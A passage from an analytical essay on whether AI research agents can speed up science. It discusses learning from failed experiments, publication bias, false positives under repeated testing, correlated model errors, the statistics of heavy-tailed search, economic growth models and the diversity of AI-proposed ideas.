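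A long run of failures gives premise 2 some support, because it is evidence that the list is incomplete, and an agent could take it as a signal to write a new one. But the failures don't show what the new list should include. Kirgis and colleagues list their agents' inability to rethink the problem at this point among the five main causes of failure.

A researcher can avoid the problem of unconceived alternatives by asking a yes-or-no question. The two strands of DNA either separate or they don't, so there is no third possibility to overlook. Platt also gives the example of whether certain particle reactions conserve parity, or mirror symmetry. Physicists thought of one experiment over supper, and by four in the morning they had a signal showing that parity is not conserved. Such a result excludes only one description, however, and physicists still had to work out how the reactions break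 the symmetry.

### Learning from failed experiments

Elimination only sorts candidates into those ruled out and those still possible. If the agent records the conditions of each trial along with the outcome, it can learn more from the same failures by training a statistical model on the recorded successes and failures. It can then use the model to rank combinations that nobody has tried.

The model needs data on both successes and failures. Suppose the baker's dough rises well with 62, 65 and 68 grams of water per 100 grams of flour. If she records only those three trials, the rule "any amount of water works" fits her notes. If she also records failures at 55 and 75 grams, the model can place the lower limit between 55 and 62 grams and the upper limit between 68 and 75.

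The best-known demonstration comes from Alexander Norquist's chemistry laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, which makes templated vanadium selenites, crystals that contain vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. Many attempts failed, and the records of these "dark reactions" stayed in old notebooks. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes how the Haverford team compiled nearly 4,000 successful and failed reactions from a decade of work for a study published in *Nature* in 2016. The team assigned almost 300 properties to each reaction and trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary separating two groups by the widest margin.

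The team then chose organic ingredients it had not tested before. The model's conditions produced crystals in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for conditions experienced chemists chose. According to ChemistryViews, the model's success rate did not depend on how closely the new ingredients resembled the old ones.

The model also led to three new hypotheses. It was hard to interpret, so the team used it to generate a decision tree, a flowchart of simple choices, and drew the hypotheses from that. One was that when the organic component has low polarizability (an electric field hardly distorts its charge), success depends on other ingredients, notably sodium. The chemists had not expected polarizability to matter in this way. This is the most favourable case for premise 2, because the team drew hypotheses from failures that went beyond the failed reactions.

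Even so, the comparison with chemists doesn't show how much the failures contributed. To measure that, the team would have to train the same model on the successes alone. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a later conference abstract on the same line of work, reports that models trained without the failed experiments were overconfident. The success was also modest compared with a breakthrough, since the goal, the family of materials and the method of synthesis were all fixed in advance.

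The Haverford group then found a flaw in its own kind of data. People had chosen the reactions, and chemists return to familiar ingredients and settings. Norquist told Chemistry World that unpopular ingredients had performed no worse than popular ones. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) trained one model on human-chosen reactions and another on reactions with randomly chosen conditions. In laboratory tests with unfamiliar ingredients, the second model predicted better and found compounds that the first would have missed.

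It matters which experiments failed, as well as whether anyone kept the results. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay from an investment firm, attributes the difficulty to selective labels. When a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, it learns nothing about the outcomes of the other four. A model trained on such records can learn to imitate the laboratory's choices without learning whether they were good. If the laboratory never used a certain kind of microscope because it couldn't afford one, the model may learn that the microscope is rarely worth using. The essay proposes that laboratories sometimes pay to run the experiment they ranked second.

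Other chemists still face both problems. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* finds that reaction data sets systematically leave out failed attempts, and that models trained on them make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules. The usual methods of estimating uncertainty don't catch these errors. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* tries to compensate for the missing failures by training models on known successes and reactions whose outcome is unknown.

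A large supply of failures can also be biased. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 experiments, but chemists mostly submitted reactions they had already tried without success. The data therefore contain few easy reactions, and a method that reliably handles those will look worse than it is.

### A shared memory of failures

Research agents could avoid some of these gaps because their work leaves a written trace anyway, but at present they waste much of it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored machine-learning research tasks. Failed runs accounted for 90 per cent of the spending. An agent that starts without a record of those runs may pay for the same failures again.

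*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) offers the clearest proposal for avoiding this. After a failed attempt, a separate curator agent reads the code, the output and any notes, and writes a short record for a shared bank. The record describes what the research agent tried and why it failed, and recommends an alternative. The curator must also fill in fields from a fixed vocabulary, including whether the fault lay in the implementation or the method, and whether the failure is local, confined to certain conditions, or general. Before the next experiment, the research agent has to adopt or reject each record and give a reason.

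Wang tested the scheme on 38 scientific programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026:

| What the agent received | Tasks passed (of 38) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 | 31.6% |
| Nothing (fresh second attempt) | 12 | 31.6% |
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 | 36.8% |
| Raw code and output, over three rounds | 17 | 44.7% |
| One record distilled from three failed rounds | 18 | 47.4% |

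Simply trying again didn't help, while a record of failure did, but only by two tasks. The distilled record beat the raw output by one task, with one extra attempt. Wang also reports that the scheme uses fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), but this counts only the stored record. Across all steps, the distilled version used about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for raw output. The curator's work would save tokens overall only if later agents used the record several times.

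One task in the set shows how such a record can help. An agent had to map brain signals from one person to another. It tried a neural network, then two more versions of the same network, and all three runs ran out of time. The curator recognised that the processor was too slow for networks of this kind on this much data. It recommended plain linear regression instead, and the next attempt passed. The failures supported only the diagnosis, while the idea of using linear regression came from the model's prior knowledge of statistics.

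Wang's more ambitious test used a recent pair of equations that describe a current interacting with waves and have no standard numerical method. Agents first ran a series of deliberately difficult simulations and built a bank of 43 negative and 15 positive records. Other agents then attempted three new problems on the same equations. They solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with only the negative records. On a different pair of equations, agents with a version of the bank solved two of four problems, and agents without any bank solved none.

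These differences are striking, though seven problems are very few. The negative records also contained remedies as well as failures. One record gave a damping strength that worked on exactly the same starting conditions as one of the three new problems. Wang points out that without this figure the agent would have known which value to avoid but not which to use. The experiment supports sharing well-written laboratory notes that include both the failures and the remedies.

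Liu and colleagues ran a harder test of a similar idea. They gave two agents the same working solution to each of five RE-Bench tasks and asked them to improve on it. One agent also received an ordinary write-up of the solution, and the other received a structured record with the dead ends and partial successes of earlier runs. The team removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the starting solution, so neither agent could copy a better one.

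The agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it chose a productive approach after 9 minutes, while the agent without the record took more than six hours to notice the same idea. On another, that agent tried a method after 19 minutes, saw it fail, and tried it again more than five hours later.

By the end, however, the agent with the record was ahead on only three tasks. On a fourth, which involved speeding up a calculation, it stayed with a design recommended in the record. The other agent kept redesigning its program, and after 48 minutes it thought of compressing the input, which was not in the record, and finished ahead. On the fifth, the agent with the record tried one suggested alternative after another, while the other agent spent all eight hours tuning a single design and won.

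When Liu and colleagues repeated those last two tasks with an older and weaker model, Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record won both. They suggest that a record helps most when an agent could not have found the same things by itself. If so, today's stronger models may gain less from a record than Sonnet 4.6 did. The winning compression step is also a small example of an unconceived alternative, because the record was a good guide to the ideas already on the list but seems to have kept the agent from looking beyond them.

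### The null result gap

The scientific literature is a much larger shared memory, but it leaves out most failures. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a set of social-science experiments in which null results trailed strong ones by 60 percentage points in the share that researchers wrote up, and by 40 points in the share that journals published. Journals dedicated to negative results have done little to change this. According to Air Street Press, the *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* published only around 200 papers between its launch in 2002 and its closure in 2017.

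Chauhan argues that agents trained on this literature will come to expect too many ideas to work, and defines the null result gap to measure the distortion:

Δ = (share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful) − (share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate)

If a field presents 92 per cent of its hypotheses as successful and 36 per cent of them hold up, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. This is Chauhan's estimate for psychology, and it is the only one of the three that follows from stated figures:

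| Field | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.56 | A replication project measured the 36% on 100 studies. The 92% is an assumption. |
| Drug discovery | 0.60 | A rough estimate, prompted by reports that much preclinical research cannot be reproduced |
| Cancer biology | 0.35 | A rough estimate, prompted by a project that repeated published experiments |

Chauhan describes all three as orders of magnitude. Even the measured part of the psychology figure may overstate the gap, because a failed replication can be a mistaken null result.

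Chauhan next argues that an agent could widen the gap when it retrieves papers, when it summarises them, and when an automated reviewer judges the outcome. Multiplying assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages gives an amplification of 2.18. Chauhan chose the factors with reference to studies of related biases but did not measure any of them in a research agent. Applied to psychology, they give a figure of 1.22, which Chauhan calls an index because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that preliminary studies have confirmed the resulting bias in AI scientists, but the work they cite is Chauhan's, which did not test any such system.

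The mechanism is plausible. Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. The early literature was large and positive, but a 2016 replication across many laboratories found little support for the effect. An agent that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion, with good citations and no invented facts.

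The null result gap compares what the literature claims with what is true, so it doesn't count unpublished failures, which matter for premise 2. If a chemistry journal prints 100 recipes that all work, while 900 failed attempts stay in notebooks, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, but a model trained on the journal would have no failures to learn from. The dark reactions were unpublished failures of this kind. Correcting false claims would help with ego depletion, but chemists would still need the records of failed reactions in the notebooks.

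Agents could supply many of the missing records, since they can write up a failure in minutes and don't need the write-up to advance a career. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think this may become necessary. Agents built on similar models and reading the same papers are likely to have the same ideas, and without shared records they would run into the same dead ends.

But the organisations that own the agents still have reasons not to publish negative results. A company that announces that a molecule failed as a catalyst has told its rivals all they need to know, and can't then sell them that information. Paying for negative results, however, rewards pointless experiments, and a dishonest company could report false failures to steer competitors away from a good idea. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that contributors put down a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found the result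 false or worthless.

A bigger archive would also preserve bad tests. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals. Only 30 per cent of them discussed statistical power, and half clearly defined a main outcome. A model that learns from such records may rate an idea as bad when it was only badly tested.

### When a failure generalises

How much a failure reveals about a different idea depends on how strongly the two ideas' results are correlated. Suppose the baker expects each of several changes to keep bread soft for 10 more hours, is equally uncertain about all of them, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve. If one change falls short, her estimate for another should fall by

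ρ × (expected result − actual result)

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. She adds 50 grams of potato and gains nothing, a shortfall of 10 hours. If the correlation between 50 grams and 60 grams is 0.9, her estimate for 60 grams drops from 10 hours to 1. If the correlation between potato and a new type of flour is 0.1, her estimate for the flour drops only to 9. At a correlation of zero, the failure has no bearing on the flour at all.

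An agent can sometimes learn these correlations from data. Air Street Press describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days on mixtures with ten adjustable variables. After each batch, a statistical model revised its estimates for untried mixtures, and the robot found some that were six times as active as those it started with. This method works when similar mixtures behave similarly and many trials are possible. It also depended on people to choose the goal and the ten variables, and the results could not change the estimate for any ingredient outside those ten.

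An agent can instead find out why something failed. Three networks that run out of time are weak evidence about brain signals, but once an agent knows that the processor was too slow, it can rule out every network of similar size without running it. It also knows that the networks would be worth trying again on a faster processor. In Wang's simulations, damping that was safe for smooth waves was 13 orders of magnitude too weak for a steep front. An agent that recorded only "this damping works" or "this damping fails" would have misled the next agent.

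Premise 2 is therefore most reliable for ideas that resemble those already tested or share a known cause of failure with them. Breakthroughs are less likely to be among these ideas. When an idea is unlike anything in the records, an agent can't get the correlation from past trials and needs a theory that connects the idea to the failures.

Occasionally the failures lead to the theory. Inventors spent centuries trying and failing to build perpetual-motion machines, and by 1775 the French Academy of Sciences had stopped considering new designs. In 1847 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point in his argument for the conservation of energy. That principle rules out machines that nobody has yet imagined, and it makes predictions that experiments can check, such as how much heat a given amount of mechanical work will produce. The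 TabPFN agent also inferred a general impossibility from failures, but it had only six of them.

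## What more trials buy

An agent that learns little from its failures can still succeed by trying more ideas. Premise 3 was that cheap trials in large numbers will turn up rare successes. If an agent tests N ideas and a share π of them work, it can expect

right ideas found = N × π × power

If an agent tested 10,000 ideas, of which 0.1 per cent work, and its tests had 80 per cent power, it would find about 8 of the 10 that work. At The AI Scientist's price of $10 to $15 a trial, each success would cost less than $20,000.

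The same tests also pass some of the wrong ideas:

wrong ideas passed = N × (1 − π) × α

If an agent tests 10,000 ideas and finds 8 real successes, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent adds about 500 false ones. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of ideas tested, so testing more ideas doesn't raise the share of successes that are real. A million ideas would yield 800 real successes and about 50,000 false ones.

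Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out the condition for trusting such a result. A positive finding is more likely to be right than wrong only if

power × R > α

where R is the number of right ideas for every wrong one. In the example, the left side is 0.0008, about a sixtieth of what it needs to be. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60 per cent power, a variant that passes the test is twelve times as likely to matter as one picked at random, but its chance is still only 0.12 per cent.

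### Testing the survivors again

The obvious remedy is to test the 508 survivors a second time, and then a third. If the errors in each round are independent, the false positives disappear quickly:

| Round | Ideas tested | Right ideas that pass | Wrong ideas that pass | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 508 | 6 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 31 | 5 | 1 | 80% |

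The two extra rounds add only about 5 per cent to the number of tests, but they reject three more of the right ideas, leaving the agent with half of those it started with. If each test takes very few resources, an agent could use extra tests to improve accuracy as well as to try more ideas. It could test every idea ten times and accept those that pass at least five. This would take 100,000 tests, but it would keep nearly all ten right ideas and, on average, less than one wrong one.

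Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies in this way. They warn that repeating weak tests does little good. With 20 per cent power, three rounds of testing would leave 1 wrong idea and, on average, fewer than 0.1 right ones. They also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

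Repetition helps only if the agent counts the negative results too. If it tests a wrong idea ten times, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one positive result. An agent that retried each idea up to ten times and reported any positive result would accept about 4,000 of the 9,990 wrong ideas.

People may have time to check only 50 results. If they picked 50 of the 508 at random, they would expect to find less than one real discovery, and running a hundred times as many trials wouldn't help. They would do better to start with the results that have the strongest evidence. Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that the calculations in Ioannidis's paper treat all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05.

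Suppose the measurements follow a bell curve and we test only for improvements. The 50 strongest results from 10,000 ideas would then include four or five right ideas, while the 48 strongest from a million would include about 38. On these assumptions, running a hundred times as many trials makes the same amount of checking about eight times as productive, which is a good argument for premise 3.

However, the calculation treats chance as the only source of error. To reach the top 48 out of a million, a result needs a p-value of about 0.00001 or less. If one wrong idea in a thousand comes with faulty code that produces a very large false gain, about a thousand such results will crowd out the real ones. Ioannidis makes a similar point about research done by people, arguing that in most fields a very large and highly significant effect may be more likely to indicate bias than a discovery.

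### When the tests share an error

Repeating an experiment also doesn't remove a fault of this kind. If the test data overlap with the training data, as they did in the AI Scientist-v2's paper on compositional generalisation, a useless method could look good on every rerun.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the wrong ideas have a fault that makes them pass every time. After three rounds, the agent has 5 right ideas and 101 wrong ones, so 5 per cent of its remaining ideas are right, rather than 80 per cent. Further rounds make this worse, because right ideas continue to fail by chance while the faulty ones always pass. After ten rounds, 1 right idea and 100 wrong ones remain.

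In a 2007 reply to Goodman and Greenland, Ioannidis gives the limit. Even if the tests never err by chance,

highest possible share right = R / (R + u)

where u is the share of wrong ideas that pass because of bias. With R at 0.001 and u at 0.01, the limit is 9 per cent. For most positive results to be right, u has to be smaller than R. If one idea in a thousand works, shared faults must affect fewer than one wrong idea in a thousand.

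Goodman and Greenland also object to the size of u that Ioannidis assumed. It was at least 10 per cent in most of his examples, which makes almost any evidence look weak. This objection counts against his claim that most published findings are false, but the limit applies whatever the value of u. Someone could measure an agent's u by giving it ideas known to be wrong and counting how many pass every repeat.

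The errors of human replications aren't fully independent either. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015), McElreath and Smaldino modelled a scientific community and found that whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable. They concluded that the most important things to improve are the false-positive rate and the share of tested ideas that are true.

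Having a different AI model check an agent's work may not provide an independent check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

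Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. All three studies examined predictions or answers to questions, but an experiment also depends on data, which a model's output can't change. A second test that uses new data or a different kind of measurement is therefore likely to be more independent than a second model's analysis of the first test.

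### The best of many draws

A breakthrough is worth far more than a typical success, but the analysis so far has only distinguished ideas that work from ideas that don't. To account for differences in value, we can treat each trial as a random draw from a distribution of values and ask how good the best draw is likely to be.

How much extra trials improve the best result depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that contains the rare, very high values. Suppose the baker's recipe changes affect how long bread stays soft, and the effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 hours. The best of 100 changes should add about 12.5 hours, or 2.5 standard deviations. The best of 10,000 should add about 19 hours, or 3.9 standard deviations, so a hundred times as much baking adds less than 7 hours to the best result.

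Under a Pareto distribution, large values are much less rare. With an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum value of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is

P(value > x) = x^(−1.5)

The best of 10,000 draws from this distribution is, on average, more than 21 times as good as the best of 100. Other distributions lie between the two, or below both:

| Distribution of value | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 | Ratio |
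|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Exponential (multiples of the mean) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Lognormal (multiples of the median) | about 14 | about 50 | about 3.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 (multiples of the minimum) | 58 | 1,243 | 21.5 |

The lognormal row assumes that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The uniform row is like a benchmark whose scores can't go above 100 per cent.

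The difference comes from how many times more attempts each further improvement takes. Under the normal distribution, that multiple keeps rising. A draw above 4 standard deviations takes 43 times as many attempts as one above 3, and a draw above 5 takes 110 times as many as one above 4. Under this Pareto distribution, doubling the value takes 2.8 times as many attempts, however high the current best is.

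The number of new records, by contrast, doesn't depend on the distribution. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, explains that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws therefore produces between four and five new records on average. The size of those records depends on the tail of the distribution. Under the normal distribution, a typical record adds about 0.3 standard deviations, while under the Pareto distribution it roughly doubles the best value so far.

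The Pareto figure is an average, pulled up by a few enormous successes. In half of all searches, the best of 10,000 draws would be below about 590, less than half the expected value. The figure also assumes that the draws are independent. If the 10,000 ideas are 100 ideas in 100 near-identical versions each, the search will do little better than 100 independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws to later work, but notes that similar results are likely to hold if the correlation fades quickly.

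A heavy tail also changes how an agent should test its ideas. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) studies companies that test product changes on some of their users. If the tail isn't too heavy, a few large experiments with high power are best. If it is very heavy, the company should test many ideas on fewer users each, because most of the gain comes from rare, large successes that even a small experiment can detect. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a company with a light tail and few users should include them all in a single test. Low power is therefore a smaller problem for an agent looking for enormous effects than for one looking for modest ones.

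### Research as search in economics

Economists have used this mathematics to explain long-run growth. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, even though the number of researchers had risen sharply. In his model, researchers draw production techniques from a fixed distribution and patent only those that beat the best existing technique. As the best technique improves, each new patent takes more draws.

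Productivity nevertheless grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. For a constant number of patents to produce that growth, each patent must on average improve on the best technique by the same percentage. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum reports that this requirement implies a Pareto distribution. The best technique then improves in proportion to

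K^(1/β)

where K is the total number of draws so far and β is the exponent. Raising K a hundredfold improves the best technique 21.5-fold if β is 1.5, tenfold if β is 2, and only 2.5-fold if β is 5.

K counts all the research that anyone has ever done, so a hundredfold increase in this year's trials isn't a hundredfold increase in K. If agents permanently raised the yearly number of trials a hundredfold, and it then grew at the same percentage rate as before, productivity would grow faster until K caught up. Growth would then return to its old rate, but from a higher level. (The other limits on pace belong to "How fast automated science could progress".)

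The researchers in Kortum's model also learn nothing from one another's failures, because he left out such spillovers for simplicity. His result therefore depends on premise 3 but not on premise 2.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, observes that new ideas often combine old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Combinations soon become so numerous that their supply hardly limits growth, which depends instead on society's ability to turn them into something usable.

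Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write this mechanism as

useful new ideas = H × p(S/H)

where H is the number of new candidates, S is the amount spent on developing them, and p is the chance that a candidate proves useful, which rises with the spending on each. To take an illustrative case, let p(x) be 1 − e^(−x) and S be 100 units. A hundred candidates then yield 63 useful ideas, a thousand yield 95, and ten thousand yield 99.5. A hundredfold increase in candidates raises the output by little more than half. A hundredfold increase in the budget would raise it almost a hundredfold, as long as candidates stayed plentiful.

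In this model, whether agents help depends on which part of the work they automate. An agent that only proposes ideas raises H, which helps little once there are many candidates. An agent that also tests them reliably has the same effect as a bigger budget. If people still have to do the testing, progress is limited by how much they can test, however many ideas agents propose.

Jones combines the two approaches. He treats an idea as a recipe and supposes that researchers have evaluated every recipe they can make from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so the number of recipes is

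K = 2^N

That number grows so fast that the economy can keep growing at a steady percentage rate even if the value of recipes follows a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or exponential, rather than Kortum's Pareto distribution.

In Jones's model, 100 ingredients give about 10^30 possible recipes, and a hundredfold increase in trials is equivalent to adding fewer than seven ingredients. It improves the best recipe by only about 7 per cent if recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, and 3 per cent if it follows a normal one. A hundredfold increase in ingredients would make the best recipe 100 times better under the exponential distribution and 10 times better under the normal one. New ideas can themselves become ingredients. Another failed combination would add no ingredients, but an agent that discovered one new, usable component would double the number of possible recipes.

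Nobody could test 10^30 recipes one by one. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof once asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss such recipes at a glance, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. This is plausible, but it means that the model relies heavily on good judgement about what not to test.

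### How heavy is the tail?

In Kortum's model, ideas come from a Pareto distribution, and a constant number of patents is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, the distribution has a thin tail, so improvements become relatively smaller and steady growth needs more and more patents.

Jones finds that the record since 1985 favours a thin tail. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors. Under Kortum's assumptions, the rise in patents should have made the economy grow eight times as fast, but it did not. Legal changes may have made patents easier to get, so Jones also considers a count of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their yearly number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it collapsed during the Second World War and changed little between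 1950 and 1980. Jones does not consider any of the available measures of innovation solid.

Other evidence points to a heavier tail. According to *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025), citation counts often follow a distribution between a lognormal and a power law (the Pareto is a power law). In the table above, the expected best rises about 3.5-fold in the lognormal row and 21.5-fold in the Pareto row, though both figures depend on the spread and exponent chosen. But citations measure attention, and researchers often cite a paper because others already have, which could produce a heavy tail even if the papers differed much less in value.

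Azevedo and colleagues measured the value of ideas more directly, using experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found that the distribution of value had extremely heavy tails. But a test on a commercial website directly measures what a change is worth, while the value of a scientific result may take decades to emerge. "Laboratory science and drug discovery" examines drug screening, a historical test closer to science.

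These figures don't establish how heavy the tail is for science as a whole, and it may well differ between fields. They also cover only ideas that people thought worth trying. If agents mostly propose small variations on known methods, the tail of their ideas could be thinner than any of these figures suggest, and they would gain less from extra trials than human researchers would.

### Choosing which ideas to test

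Choosing ideas better can achieve more than testing more of them. The agent with 10,000 ideas might first use a predictive model to choose the most promising 1,000. If this selection keeps 8 of the 10 right ideas, about 6 right ideas and 50 wrong ones will pass the first round of tests, compared with 8 and 500 without the selection. The agent makes a fifth fewer discoveries but does a tenth of the testing, and the share of its reported successes that are right rises from 1.6 to 11 per cent.

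In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) analyse AI as a tool for this kind of ranking. They criticise Jones's approach because it requires evaluating every possibility, when tests in practice are expensive. In their model, an AI estimates each candidate's chance of success. A researcher tests the candidates in order, starting with the most likely, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's expected payoff is less than the cost of testing it.

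Suppose a successful drug is worth $100 million and a test costs $2 million, so a candidate is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 2 per cent. Chemists have 20 candidates and give each a 3 per cent chance. If they stop at the first success, they will run about 15 tests on average, have a 46 per cent chance of finding a drug, and can expect a profit of $15 million.

An AI then divides the same 20 candidates into five with a 10 per cent chance and fifteen with a chance of less than 1 per cent. Only the first five are now worth testing. The chemists run fewer tests, about 4 on average, and their expected profit more than doubles to $33 million. They find a drug 41 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before, because they no longer test the other fifteen. Agrawal and colleagues show that better predictions can also increase the number of trials, if they make more candidates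 worth testing.

They also apply an older result of Weitzman's about search order. If two candidates have the same expected value and cost the same to test, the researcher should start with the one that has the lower chance of success and the higher payoff. A 1 per cent chance of $1 billion should be tested before a 10 per cent chance of $100 million, because a success would be large enough to end the search. This favours ambitious ideas if the ranking can estimate both their chances and their payoffs.

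The basic model assumes that a positive test is always right, so it leaves out the false positives discussed at the start of this section. It does include the cost of testing, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that society may not realise the gains from better predictions without large investments in testing capacity. Laboratories can test many candidates in parallel, which is quick but wastes tests if an early candidate works, or one at a time, which avoids that waste but is slow. Faster tests help the second method more, which is one argument for laboratories where robots run the experiments.

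Ranking also requires data to predict from. In *AI in Science* (2026), the same economists expect stronger tools in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where surprising observations are scarce. They also see stronger tools for design, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, than for coming up with questions. Their 2023 model applies to design spaces that someone has already defined, such as all the molecules chemists could build from a given set of parts, so ranking, like elimination, misses any candidate that isn't on the list.

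## Whether AI systems propose ideas worth testing

Premise 4 was that some of the ideas AI systems try would be breakthroughs. A single example would make that true, so no average can refute it. But averages are still relevant to how many trials an agent would need, and to whether extra trials would produce new ideas or repeat earlier ones.

An idea can be good in four separate ways. It is novel if nobody has proposed it before, feasible if someone could test it with the means available, and true if it is right. It is important if, supposing it were true, it would change what others can do or think. The baker could have an idea with any one of these qualities and none of the others:

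| Idea | Its only quality | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed bakers on Mars would get slightly paler crusts | Novelty | Nobody can test it, nothing suggests it is true, and nothing would follow from it |
| Knocking on the oven door makes the crust slightly darker | Feasibility | It is an old superstition, false, and of no use to anyone |
| Some baker in ancient Egypt once burned a loaf | Truth | Everyone assumes it already, nobody can check, and nothing depends on it |
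| Somewhere there is a spice that keeps bread fresh for ever | Importance | It is an old wish, almost certainly false, and no test can last for ever |

A breakthrough needs an idea that is novel, true, important and testable, because without a test nobody would know that it was true. Most research on AI ideas measures either how novel the ideas are or how much they differ from one another, because a computer can estimate both from the text. Finding out whether an idea is true takes an experiment, and it can take decades to learn whether it is important.

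### How widely the ideas range

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and collected the 219,655 research ideas they proposed, across 155 research areas in 12 fields. They tried five ways of organising the work, from a single prompt to a tournament of rival hypotheses, each with five models: GPT-5.4 and four small models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Hermes and Qwen families. They asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they demanded ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

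To compare the ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The human papers in the first row below are those the systems started from, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
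| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, that of the 20 most similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas included a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 per cent included a new method. The 10.5 per cent amounts to about 23,000 questions, though some may have already appeared in other papers.

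The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because the later human papers came from many teams with their own data and interests, and included only ideas that worked well enough to write up. The citation score is also crude, since the citations of similar papers only weakly predict a paper's own citations (a rank correlation of 0.155). GPT-5.4 matched the human papers on this score, but its ideas were less varied than those of the other four models. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in every field except mathematics.

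One way to get more variety is to ask models from several companies. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to write ten new hypotheses extending each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models, where 1 means identical.

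The team also calculated how many distinct hypotheses each set amounted to. Ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The calculations for premise 3 assumed independent draws, but on this evidence ten draws are equivalent to three or four independent ones. The experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether ten scientists asked to extend the same paper would have produced more distinct hypotheses.

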